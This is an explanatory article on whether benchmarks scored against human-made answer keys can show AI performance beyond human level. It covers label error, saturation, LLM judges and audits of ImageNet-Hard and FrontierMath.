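# Can benchmarks built from human labels measure performance beyond human level?

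## What does a benchmark built from human labels measure?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It has a fixed set of items (such as questions, images or pieces of code), a reference label for each item, and a rule for scoring a system's answers. The reference label is the answer counted as correct. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items on which the system's answer matches the label. When the task is to find things, such as bugs in a program, evaluators usually report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of known bugs that the system finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are counted as correct.

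The labels in a human-labelled benchmark are people's judgements, such as a radiologist's marks on a scan or a crowd worker's decision about whether a comment is insulting. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, puts this arrangement at the bottom of its ladder of evaluation, where human judgements directly define the standard. A score on such a benchmark therefore measures agreement with the people who made the answer key, and reflects correctness only to the extent that those people were right.

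The true answer is the correct one, whether or not anybody knows it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's label as the true answer plus an error, just as survey researchers treat a response to a question about hours of television watched. Some of the error comes from the item, as when the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves readers unsure whether the bird or the cage can talk. Some comes from the person, as an annotator without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it comes up. Some comes from the moment, as when a tired annotator mislabels an item they labelled correctly the day before.

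Averaging over many annotators removes most of the errors caused by tiredness and some of those caused by personal habit. It cannot remove mistakes that an item leads everyone to make, and a system better than the annotators would lose points for avoiding them. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks with no single truth, such as judging whether a post is hateful, where each annotator may have their own true label. On such tasks, it isn't clear what being better than people would mean.

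### Human baseline, label quality and saturation

The score humans get on a benchmark, the accuracy of its answer key, and the point at which it stops distinguishing between good systems can vary independently. People who argue about benchmarks often conflate them.

The human baseline is the score people get on the test. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) notes that benchmarks from language understanding to Go and StarCraft often use human performance as the main standard of comparison. How useful that comparison is depends on who took the test. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, asks designers to explain how they measured human performance and whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of participants, the field of any "experts" among them,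 and the resources they had.

Models can outscore human experts on a benchmark whose answer key humans wrote. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that domain experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while leading models score 85–88%. This is possible because the person who writes a question can know its answer thoroughly, while another expert seeing it for the first time may not. If the answer key is correct, the models are better at those questions than those experts.

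Label quality is how often the reference label is the true answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of ten benchmarks of common-sense and social reasoning and had 240 people recruited online rate the answer options on a slider. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the benchmark's label, and on 26.7% of the items fewer than half did. One item asks whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. Most participants leaned towards yes, but the benchmark's label is "unsupportive". Disagreement doesn't prove a label wrong, since crowds make mistakes too, and several of these tasks concern irony or morals, where there may be no correct answer. But these benchmarks test everyday social judgement, and it is hard to see why a label should count as correct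 there when most people reject it.

The human baseline and the quality of the labels are easiest to confuse when both come from the same raters. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which assesses the quality of scientific figures, an AI agent's rating falls within one point of the averaged human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters fall within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. This gap does not by itself show that the agent rates figures better than humans do. An average of several people is steadier than any one of them, so a system that gives middling ratings will be closer to the average than the people are to one another. The paper warns against a superhuman reading only for captions, where its raters disagreed most, but the warning applies more widely. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) has the same pattern on a small scale. Four annotators graded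 the same 168 images, and pairs of them agreed exactly about 58% of the time, while an automated judge matched their majority verdict 68% of the time. The paper concludes only that replacing the judge with a fifth human would not make the measurement more reliable, which seems about right.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading scores converge. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 reach 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. That count depends heavily on how the error is calculated. Their formula treats a test of n items as if it had only √n, so a 1,000-item test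 would still count as highly saturated if the best model scored 92% and the fifth-best 88%. When they used the full test size instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them remained in the same class. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can be high even on a test where every model does badly.

Akhtar and colleagues say that reaching human level does not imply saturation, because models can still differ from one another above it, and that saturation may simply mean the systems have mastered the task. A benchmark can saturate without any label error. For example, a test of two-digit addition has a flawless key, and every strong system gets full marks. Saturation and label error overlap on the hardest items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how, once models solve the easy majority of items, only the hardest ones, written by elite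 evaluators, still distinguish between models. Those are presumably also the items on which the evaluators are most likely to be wrong.

### What stands behind a label

Suppose somebody disputes a reference label. What would settle the matter differs a good deal from one benchmark to the next.

Some human labels record opinions, with no independent correct answer to check them against. *TASTE* (2026) collects the preferences of a panel of five designers between AI-generated graphic designs and scores systems on how well they predict the panel's majority vote. A designer picked at random agrees with that majority about 74% of the time. The paper treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect, because the system has probably seen the answers or something is wrong with the labels.

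A label is better founded when the labeler had more time or better tools than the test-taker. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes a 2020 analysis by Strittmatter and colleagues that used chess engines to estimate the quality of each move in games from 125 years of professional tournaments. The players competed against the clock and without help. The engines are far stronger than the players were, so engine evaluations can distinguish the best players from other excellent ones.

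A benchmark's builder can also set the correct answer in advance. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who instructs someone to write a 7. The result is a 7 by its creator's intent, even if most viewers take it for a 1. Such a label can be right when nearly every human reader is wrong, but it records what the writer meant, not what the mark looks like.

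An executable check doesn't need a stored answer. A person can test a sorting program by running it on a shuffled list and checking whether the numbers come out in order, even if they are a much worse programmer than the system that wrote it. An article in ACM Queue on evaluating models that outperform their evaluators calls this functional correctness. A verifier is anything that decides whether an output is correct, such as a person, another model, a test or a program that checks proofs. In environment-based verification, the decision depends on what happens when someone runs or uses the output, not on anyone's opinion of it.

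Two chess programs can also be compared without an answer key, because the rules of chess determine who won. The same ACM Queue article lists comparative evaluation, which sets AI systems against each other, among its strategies. Such a comparison needs similar rules to determine the winner, because if spectators vote for the answer they prefer, the label is again an opinion.

Finally, a label can come from a later outcome. For example, a reviewer may approve a change to a program that crashes a server a week later. Software companies collect many of these production signals, or data from real use, such as failures, incidents, reverted changes and user behaviour. They produce some of these signals on purpose through canary releases, in which they give a change to a small share of users or machines first and compare the results with the rest.

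These sources are not sharply separated. A person wrote the test that the program has to pass, and a person may have to decide which change brought the server down. But in each case something other than the labeller's opinion can show that the label is wrong, and the designers' panel has no such check.

### The grandmasters and the chess programs

David Manheim's undated essay *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* gives a clear version of the argument that human-labelled benchmarks stop working at human level. Manheim is head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. He asks the reader to imagine that it is 1970 and researchers want to measure progress in computer chess. The program Mac Hack VI wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters. The researchers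 could have grandmasters grade moves, then score each program on how often it finds the best one, or at least avoids blunders. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, ranking the programs roughly by their real strength. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters favour aren't always the ones that win. Ten years later, with every engine stronger than the best human, the grades would have been meaningless.

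AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at beginner level by 1957, with a rating of about 800 on the Elo scale, which derives ratings from game results. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though one match win does not show that it was the stronger player overall. The top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006, at 2902 against 2851, and reached 3558 by 2020. If human and machine ratings are roughly comparable, programs gained about 650 points after passing the best human, nearly a third of the distance from a beginner to the highest-rated human in history. A test scored against grandmasters' answers to chess positions would have registered little of that gain. A program could still have raised its score by correcting its mistakes on positions the grandmasters had judged correctly, but improving on positions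 they had misjudged would have lowered it.

A benchmark built from human labels scores a system by how often its answers match the labels. When a label is wrong, a system that gives the true answer loses the point, while one that repeats the labeller's mistake gains it. A perfect imitation of the labeller therefore gets full marks, and any system more accurate than the labeller must score lower. The score alone doesn't show whether a system's answer differed from the label because the system was wrong or because the label was.

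Nobody ran this test, and it assumes that graders stick to their verdicts. A grandmaster who sees an engine's surprising move, and then sees how the game goes, may change their mind. Manheim also limits the claim to tasks where the best humans fall far short of perfection and no objective measure exists. This excludes domains with competition, checkable proofs, or measurable outcomes such as road accidents and later diagnoses. Manheim's argument also includes a separate problem, saturation. People and AI systems both get perfect scores in contest mathematics and programming, so the test cannot show how much better one is than the other. Harder problems would fix saturation, but harder chess positions would not fix an answer key written by players weaker than the engine being tested.

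In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) gives several reasons why a model trained on human output might surpass humans. For instance, it might find cycles in astronomical records that the observers had missed. Cunningham reports little evidence of models surpassing humans in this way, but argues that the human labels in many benchmarks make such evidence harder to find.

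### Which humans?

Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean "far better than the top humans". Other writers use different reference points. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines human-level artificial general intelligence as roughly the level of the median person, and reserves "superintelligence" for a system far beyond that level across virtually all domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares the machine with a well-educated adult. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a scale with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a superhuman level only for systems that outperform everyone. Deep Blue is placed at the 99th-percentile level and the modern chess engine Stockfish at the superhuman level.

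The distance between these bars can be large. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* reports that game-playing programs took about four decades to cross it in chess and two in backgammon. Romero and colleagues object that most human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, often students or crowd workers. They propose to give each item a level of −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that could solve it, and they estimate the base of the logarithm from test data. In base 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. They use a language model to extrapolate from the people tested to everybody else, which is a weakness of the method. The scale also cannot assign a level to an item that no human can solve, since p is then zero.

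All of these definitions compare the system with individuals. Teams often spend months on difficult work, and a system might outperform every member working alone but still do worse than the team.

The force of Manheim's argument differs for each bar, because a benchmark can't show that a system is better than the process that produced its answer key. If a good specialist labelled a set of legal questions in an afternoon, a high score can show that a system is better than the average office worker, and probably better than the average lawyer, but not that it is better than that specialist. If a panel of leading specialists spent three months on the same questions, arguing over each one and looking up the cases, their key could show that a system is better than any one of them working alone for an hour, but not that it is better than the panel.

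## How do human labels limit the score?

The problem with the grandmasters' answer key can affect any test with fixed labels. If every item has one true answer and a share e of the labels are wrong, a system's measured accuracy can differ from its true accuracy by at most e, because matching a correct label is the same as being right. For example, if 5% of the labels are wrong and a system scores 90%, its true accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

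That uncertainty matters much more for strong systems than for weak ones. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives the example of a filter that misclassifies 0.5% of messages. If 6% of the labels are wrong, its measured error rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% could measure anywhere from 5% to 7%, so it might look better. The 6% is realistic, since people who sort email by hand get 3–7% of messages wrong in the studies the paper cites.

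Suppose one annotator wrote the whole answer key and got a share e of the items wrong, so their accuracy is 1 − e. A system that scores s against this key has a true accuracy of at least s − e. The score alone can prove that the system is more accurate than the annotator only if s − e is greater than 1 − e, which would require a score above 100%. A perfect score means that the system gave the same answers as the annotator, including the wrong ones.

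A score above 1 − e is a bad sign, because only a share 1 − e of the labels are correct and a system can go higher only by repeating wrong ones. On a test with 5% wrong labels, a system that scores 99% must have repeated at least four-fifths of the mistakes. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) estimates this limit for a dataset that tests whether a model can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Based on 197 clips and one listener, it estimates that about 97.1% of the test labels are correct, so a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labeller's errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so the labels weren't yet what limited its score.

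### How a better system can score lower

If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are mislabelled, a system that copies every label scores 100% but is right on only 95% of the items. A system that is right on 99% of the items, including all 50 mislabelled ones, scores 94%, because it loses credit for those 50 items and for the 10 it gets wrong.

To see when this happens in general, let k be the share of all items on which a system repeats a wrong label, and r the share on which it gives the true answer despite a wrong label. Then:

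measured accuracy − true accuracy = k − r

A better system scores below a worse one exactly when the worse system's k − r exceeds the better system's k − r by more than the better system's true lead. In the example, k − r is +5 percentage points for the copying system and −5 for the other, a difference of 10. The better system's true lead is 4 points, so it scores 6 points lower.

The difference in k − r between two test-takers can never exceed 2e, so one that leads by more than 2e is more accurate whatever the label errors look like. Human-labelled benchmarks can therefore still show that systems beat many people. On GPQA Diamond, the best models lead domain experts by about 15 points. Sampling error aside, that lead would mean the models are more accurate as long as fewer than 7.5% of the labels were wrong.

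Very different systems can also get the same score. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, consider a test on which 90% of the labels are correct. A perfect classifier scores 90%. So does a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all the wrong labels and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of the items. Knowing the exact error rate of the labels isn't enough to distinguish the two, because the score also depends on whether the classifier's errors fall on the same items as the labellers' errors.

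*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found some evidence of ranking reversals with real systems. It took the test sets of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and removed correctly labelled images one at a time, so that mislabelled images made up a growing share of the rest. At some of these shares, models ranked differently on the original labels than on the corrected ones. Newer and more flexible models tended to rank higher on the original labels. The high shares of mislabelled images were artificial, but the more flexible models seem to have learned more of the labelling mistakes.

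Cormack and Kołcz found a case of this when they ran 17 spam filters on about 80,000 emails. One filter, tuned to tolerate mislabelled training data, came first in head-to-head comparisons under all three sets of human labels. But under the human labels it ranked in the middle on a different measure, how well a filter's confidence scores separate spam from other mail. When they replaced the human labels with labels made by combining the filters' outputs, it came first on that measure too. Cormack and Kołcz admit that such labels may favour whatever the filters have in common, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

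### When the ranking survives

Suppose instead that there are only two possible answers and that the system's errors have nothing to do with the labeller's. Let m be the system's true error rate. The system matches the label when both are right, which happens on a share (1 − m)(1 − e) of the items. It also matches when both are wrong, on a share me, because with two answers there is only one way to be wrong. Adding these gives:

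measured agreement = (1 − e) − m(1 − 2e)

With 5% wrong labels, a perfect system has an expected score of 95%, a system that is right on 99% of items gets 94.1%, and one that only matches the annotator's accuracy gets 90.5%. Each one-point gain in true accuracy adds 0.9 points to the expected score. As long as the labels are right more than half the time, better systems score higher, up to a maximum of 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong labels. An evaluator who knew e and knew that the errors were independent could conclude from a score above 90.5% that the system was better than the annotator. Methods that recover true accuracy from annotator agreement, such as the one in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), build on this possibility.

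Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a version of this result for any number of classes. A perfect classifier has the highest expected score, again 1 − e, if the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class and the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one.

The theorem covers only the top place, so a less accurate system can still outscore a more accurate one lower in the ranking. Suppose half of a set of comments are insulting, and annotators mislabel 5% of the insults and 25% of the harmless comments. One system's only mistakes are missing 10% of the insults, so it is right on 95% of all comments. Another's only mistakes are flagging 16% of the harmless comments, so it is right on 92%. Measured against the annotators' labels, the first system's expected score is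 80.5% and the second's is 81%. Mistakes on harmless comments lower the score less because the labels for those comments are wrong more often.

Sampling error can also hide a real difference between two systems when some labels are wrong. On 1,000 items, a score of around 94% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system has an expected score of 95%, and a system that is wrong on one item in fifty has an expected score of 93.2%. Comparing only the overall scores, as if they came from separate samples, gives a margin of error of about 2.1 points on the difference, so the 1.8-point gap would not count as significant. With no wrong labels, the expected scores would be 100% and 98%, and the gap would be significant.

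The worst-case bound of Chen and colleagues is looser. With 1,000 items, a system's long-run agreement with the labels is, with 99% confidence, no more than 4.8 points below its measured score. They call this very tight, and it may be tight enough for choosing between training settings. But if the labels are 95% accurate, the bound would guarantee a true accuracy of only about 94.7% even for a system that scored 95%, which is no better than the annotator's.

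Adding more test items can help compensate for labelling errors. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) found that surprisingly few imperfectly labelled items can be worth one perfectly labelled item, assuming independent errors and a known mislabelling rate. The number needed rises as systems improve. By the formula above, with 5% of labels wrong, it takes about 1.7 noisy items to replace a clean one when the system is right 90% of the time, and about seven when it is right 99% of the time.

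A remedy that takes less work is to compare two systems item by item. The perfect system and the one that errs on one item in fifty would disagree on 20 of the 1,000 items, and the labels would match the perfect system's answers on about 19 of them. Cormack and Kołcz could separate 122 of their 136 pairs of filters this way, even though nearly all filters next to each other in the ranking had overlapping error bars. However, a true difference of half a point amounts to about five items, too few to show with confidence which system is better. If the systems share the labeller's mistakes, the item-by-item comparison will also be wrong.

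### Do systems share the labellers' mistakes?

So a lot depends on whether errors are independent, and some form of independence is a common assumption. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) lists ten lines of work on modelling noisy labels, seven of which assume that labellers' errors are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. Resnick and colleagues think it is generally unsafe to assume that a classifier's errors are unrelated to people's, because the classifier may use different features of an item or process them differently.

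Annotators and systems may make the same errors partly because of the misleading items that Chew and colleagues describe. If a blurred photograph of a dog looks like a wolf, both may call it a wolf.

Training is another reason, although it doesn't pass on every kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues give a toy example with eight possible inputs and a 25% chance that any training label is wrong. After eight training examples, the model has memorised the noise and is right on 75% of the inputs. After 32, correct labels outnumber random errors for each input, and the model is right on all of them. More data doesn't correct mistakes that follow a pattern. If annotators label every sarcastic comment as an insult, more data will only reinforce that mistake in the model, and its answers will match the test labels on exactly the items where those labels are wrong.

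El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, suspect that models get some superhuman scores by reproducing patterns in the labels on tasks where annotators disagree. They had people do the same tasks as 13 embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The best model averaged 80.1% and the humans 77.6%. Models fell outside the human margin of error on 14 of 26 tasks, often those where annotators disagreed. On grouping scientific papers, for instance, agreement between annotators was no better than chance. The evidence is fairly weak, since each task had at most 50 items and two annotators, and a model that was better than humans at an ambiguous task could produce the same scores.

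### Bugs that nobody listed

In open-ended tasks, labels can be missing as well as wrong. Suppose a program has ten real bugs and the people who built the benchmark found four of them. An AI reviewer finds nine real bugs, including those four. Its recall is 100%, because it found every known bug, but its precision is 44%, because only four of its nine findings are labeled as bugs. A reviewer that finds only the four known bugs gets 100% on both.

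A reviewer that reported the four known bugs and five imaginary ones would get the same 100% recall and 44% precision as the one that found nine real bugs. A reviewer that found the other six real bugs but none of the four known ones would score zero on both.

The earlier bound doesn't help here. With a fixed set of items, one can estimate e by rechecking a sample of the labels. Estimating how many bugs are missing from a list would require a bug-finding method that the people who made the list didn't have. Search-engine evaluation has a similar problem. Cormack and Kołcz describe the usual practice, called pooling, in which assessors judge the top-ranked documents from each system and assume that all others are irrelevant. A later system that finds relevant documents outside the pool gets no credit for them.

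People can check the extra findings. If an AI reviewer claims that a certain input crashes the program, a developer can run the program on that input. The score is then limited to bugs that people can confirm once they are pointed out, and people can probably confirm far more bugs than they can find unaided.

### Items that never reach the test

Benchmark builders often drop items on which annotators disagree. Santhoshkumar similarly held back two groups of clips at first, because the transcript and the other speaker's behaviour gave conflicting evidence about whether the speaker had finished. This caution is reasonable because labels can be less reliable where sources disagree. An AI model later relabelled the clips, and Santhoshkumar estimates that the final labels are right 99.3% of the time where the model agreed with the original rule-based labels and 93.5% of the time where it didn't.

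Dropping the questions that experts disagree on can shrink a stronger system's measured lead, because those questions are often the hard ones, where it has the most room to outscore experts. For example, experts might agree on 80% of a benchmark's questions and disagree on the rest. If the average expert is right on 98% of the agreed questions and 60% of the disputed ones, while an AI system is right on 99% and 90%, the system leads by almost 7 points overall. Without the disputed questions, it leads by 1 point.

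Filtering also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose two annotators label each item with one of two answers, and the builder keeps only the items on which they agree. If each annotator makes independent mistakes 5% of the time, both will be wrong together on only one item in 400. But if one item in 50 misleads everybody, all of those items pass the filter and make up about nine in ten of the remaining wrong labels. A system is more likely to share these mistakes than random slips, so filtering reduces e but makes the assumption of independence less plausible.

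Before applying the filter, benchmark builders leave out questions that nobody can answer, because they have no reference label to score answers against. A system that could answer those questions would get no credit for it.

### Judges tuned to agree with people

Having people grade every answer is slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use a language model as the judge and check its grades against human ones. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) calls agreement with human judgments "a central requirement" for this kind of evaluation. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators labelled 90 responses, and the judge matched their labels 86.7% of the time. After correcting for chance, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

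Evaluators often also adjust the judge until it agrees with the human labels. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers graded 540 model outputs by hand for faithfulness, then repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring its grades closer to theirs. If the judge detects an error that the people missed, this counts as a disagreement, which the next revision will tend to remove. Two judges in the study also graded fluency more strictly than the annotators did. The paper records this as a bias, and it may well be one, but the grades would also be stricter if the judges had detected awkward phrasing that the annotators let pass.

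The earlier bound applies to judges too. If 5% of the human labels are wrong and a judge disagrees with the labels 10% of the time, its true error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, so agreement alone can't show that it is better than the annotators. A judge could still be better. Santhoshkumar chose the AI model that relabelled the Tamil clips because it agreed with a human listener on 97.5% of the 197 test clips. On three of those clips, all seven candidate models disagreed with the listener, and someone who replayed the clips found that the models were right. Confirming this still required a person, and it worked because a person could hear the mistakes.

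A judge can also be poor despite high agreement. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by s, the share of correct answers it accepts, and α, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a system's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share sθ + α(1 − θ) of its answers. The formula for independent errors above is the special case where s = 1 − e and α = e. A judge's usefulness depends on the difference s − α, which can be small even when the judge is usually right. GPT-5.5 correctly answers about 80% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time as a judge of GPT-5.5. Choi and colleagues estimate that correcting for its errors would take four times as many human labels as having people check GPT-5.5's answers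 directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and system they tried on this exam would save any human labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluators either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. Adding judges helps less than one might hope, because models make many of the same mistakes. Going by its title, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges counted for only about two independent votes.

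### What the arithmetic proves

The arithmetic proves that a score against a fixed answer key cannot, by itself, show a system to be more accurate than whoever produced the key, however people and systems make their mistakes. Progress can still show up in the scores. It may stop showing up, or better systems may even score lower, if weaker systems share enough of the labellers' mistakes that a stronger system loses more by avoiding them than it gains elsewhere. Differences in label quality between classes can also cause reversals, but shared mistakes are what let a system score above 1 − e by copying. Systems plausibly share many of their labellers' mistakes, but the evidence is thin, and somebody would have to show it for each benchmark.

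Resnick and colleagues argue that the problem is uncommon in practice. They say it arises only when a task has an objective answer, nobody can obtain that answer, and a mistake on a borderline item does as much harm as a mistake on an obvious one. This is fairly convincing for tasks like comment moderation, where missing a blatant insult is worse than missing a doubtful one, but less so for tests of ability beyond human level. A subtle bug in a program objectively exists even if nobody has noticed it, and it can do as much damage as an obvious one. Bugs that people can't find are also the most important ones to include in such a test.

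## Have existing benchmarks reached that limit?

When leading systems get nearly everything right on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that systems still get wrong. This method also selects mislabelled items, because a system that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Two research teams have relabelled the 50,000 images in its validation set, so Guo could compare the old labels with new ones. According to the relabelling Guo mainly uses, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

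Guo then found 1,892 images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet all got wrong. Among those the relabellers could decide on, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming a different one. Only 11% were what such a filter is supposed to find, correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark, was built with a filter of this kind that kept images a model called CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and Guo could check 5,464 of these against the new labels. For 32% of the checked images, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct. The best of the 103 classifiers Guo tested scores 62.5% on the checked images, and 51% of its errors fall on the ones with no correct label, so about half of the apparent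 room for improvement on these images comes from wrong labels.

The effect of correcting the labels depends on the scoring method. If the new labels count as correct alongside the old ones, the best classifier's score rises from 62.5% to 70.5%, but it still gets credit for matching old labels that are wrong. Guo also tried a stricter scoring that credits only objects the relabellers found in the picture and leaves out images with no ImageNet object. On the remaining 4,767 images, the score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. Two kinds of error nearly cancel, because the old labels denied the classifier credit on about 9% of these images for naming something that was in the picture and gave it credit on about 8% for naming something that wasn't.

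This is better evidence of shared mistakes than the studies in the previous section. Guo's figures imply that on the images with no correct label, the best classifier matched the original label about four times in ten. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would almost never do that. The classifier may have picked up the same confusions from ImageNet's training labels, or the images may mislead everybody. Some of the "mistakes" may also be correct, since the two relabellings agree on only 86% of ImageNet's images about whether the original label is right.

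A classifier that never made a mistake could score at most about 68% against the original labels. The best classifier scored 62.5%, close to that limit, but roughly 13 points of its score came from matching wrong labels. Any other answers on those images would have lowered its score to about 49% without making it less accurate.

The order of the classifiers changed little under the stricter scoring, and those in the top ten moved by two places at most. The classifiers probably share many of the same mistakes, so errors in the answer key move their scores by similar amounts. A new system that made different mistakes could still be ranked too high or too low.

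Selecting images that classifiers get wrong doesn't have to fill a benchmark with wrong labels. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, but its builders then had people pick out clear images of single objects. An annotator relabelled a sample of 200 without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images that could be decided, 10% had a wrong label, about the same as in ImageNet. Guo also found 444 ImageNet images that most of the 66 classifiers got wrong and that, according to both relabellings, show only the labelled object. Other classifiers scored 44% on them. Hard images with correct labels exist, but Guo had to search 5,735 candidates to find these 444.

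Builders of text benchmarks use the same kind of filter. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, accepted only questions that the models of the time failed. Guo studied images, so the results don't show how many of that exam's answers are wrong, but they are a good reason to check the questions that remain unsolved.

### Superhuman scores in language tests

Claims that language systems had passed human level are older than today's chatbots. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined several of them. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English comprehension tasks, the leading systems beat the human baseline on six, and people ranked eighth overall. On SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, people ranked thirtieth.

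Most of the reported problems were in the human baseline. People and systems had usually answered different items. On one task with yes-or-no questions, the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. On another task, the workers who set the baseline earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Better pay and a larger sample would fix these problems without changing any labels.

Some of the labels were wrong too. In one passage, shower gel is described as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the labeled answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader would get this question wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar questions might get it right by picking up an accidental pattern in how the answers were written.

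In 2023, only specialised systems had superhuman scores, and ChatGPT scored below the human baseline on several SuperGLUE tasks. General-purpose models have since saturated many of the tests that replaced SuperGLUE, and researchers have kept moving to harder versions, such as from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. Researchers have also got better at comparing people with machines. In HUME, for example, El Assadi and colleagues gave people and embedding models the same items, and people came fourth overall.

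The models' leads over people in HUME may not all show greater skill. In one task, annotators had to assign a single emotion to sentences such as "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous". They matched the answer key only 45.8% of the time and often disagreed with each other. El Assadi and colleagues give the best model's score as 87.1%, but they report the same figure as its average over four English classification tasks, so its score on this one is uncertain. They attribute this score, among others, to patterns in the labels. That seems likely, since it's hard to see what it would mean to be so much better than people at naming the emotion in a sentence with no clear emotion.

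Grouping scientific papers by subject gives a similar gap between model and annotators, 84.6% against 49.2%, but the labels come from the subject categories on the arXiv preprint server. A high score shows that a model can predict those categories better than the annotators could. Many papers belong to several fields, so the model's grouping isn't necessarily better.

The best model scored 96.4% on ranking search results by relevance, while the human annotators scored 87.2%. The annotators largely agreed with each other, so ambiguity can't easily explain the model's lead. But they were co-authors of the study with no special training in the tasks, and El Assadi and colleagues expect that experts would do better. The result shows that the model outperformed these annotators, but it doesn't show that the model outperformed whoever made the answer key. A native or near-native speaker scored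 95% on judging sentiment in Arabic, compared with 77.5% for the best model.

### FrontierMath's wrong answers and its last problems

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 make up the main set, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems.

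In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It then had people review them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

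That is far more than the 5% label error rate assumed in the earlier examples, even though these labels came from specialists who took their time. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had a wrong stored answer, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set. The limit was probably somewhat higher, since an error in a problem's wording doesn't always make the stored answer wrong.

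No system had come close to that limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems on the uncorrected Tier 4, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%. So label errors were lowering scores but weren't yet what stopped the best models, though they soon would have been. Correcting the errors raised scores for all models and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's digest of Epoch AI's posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

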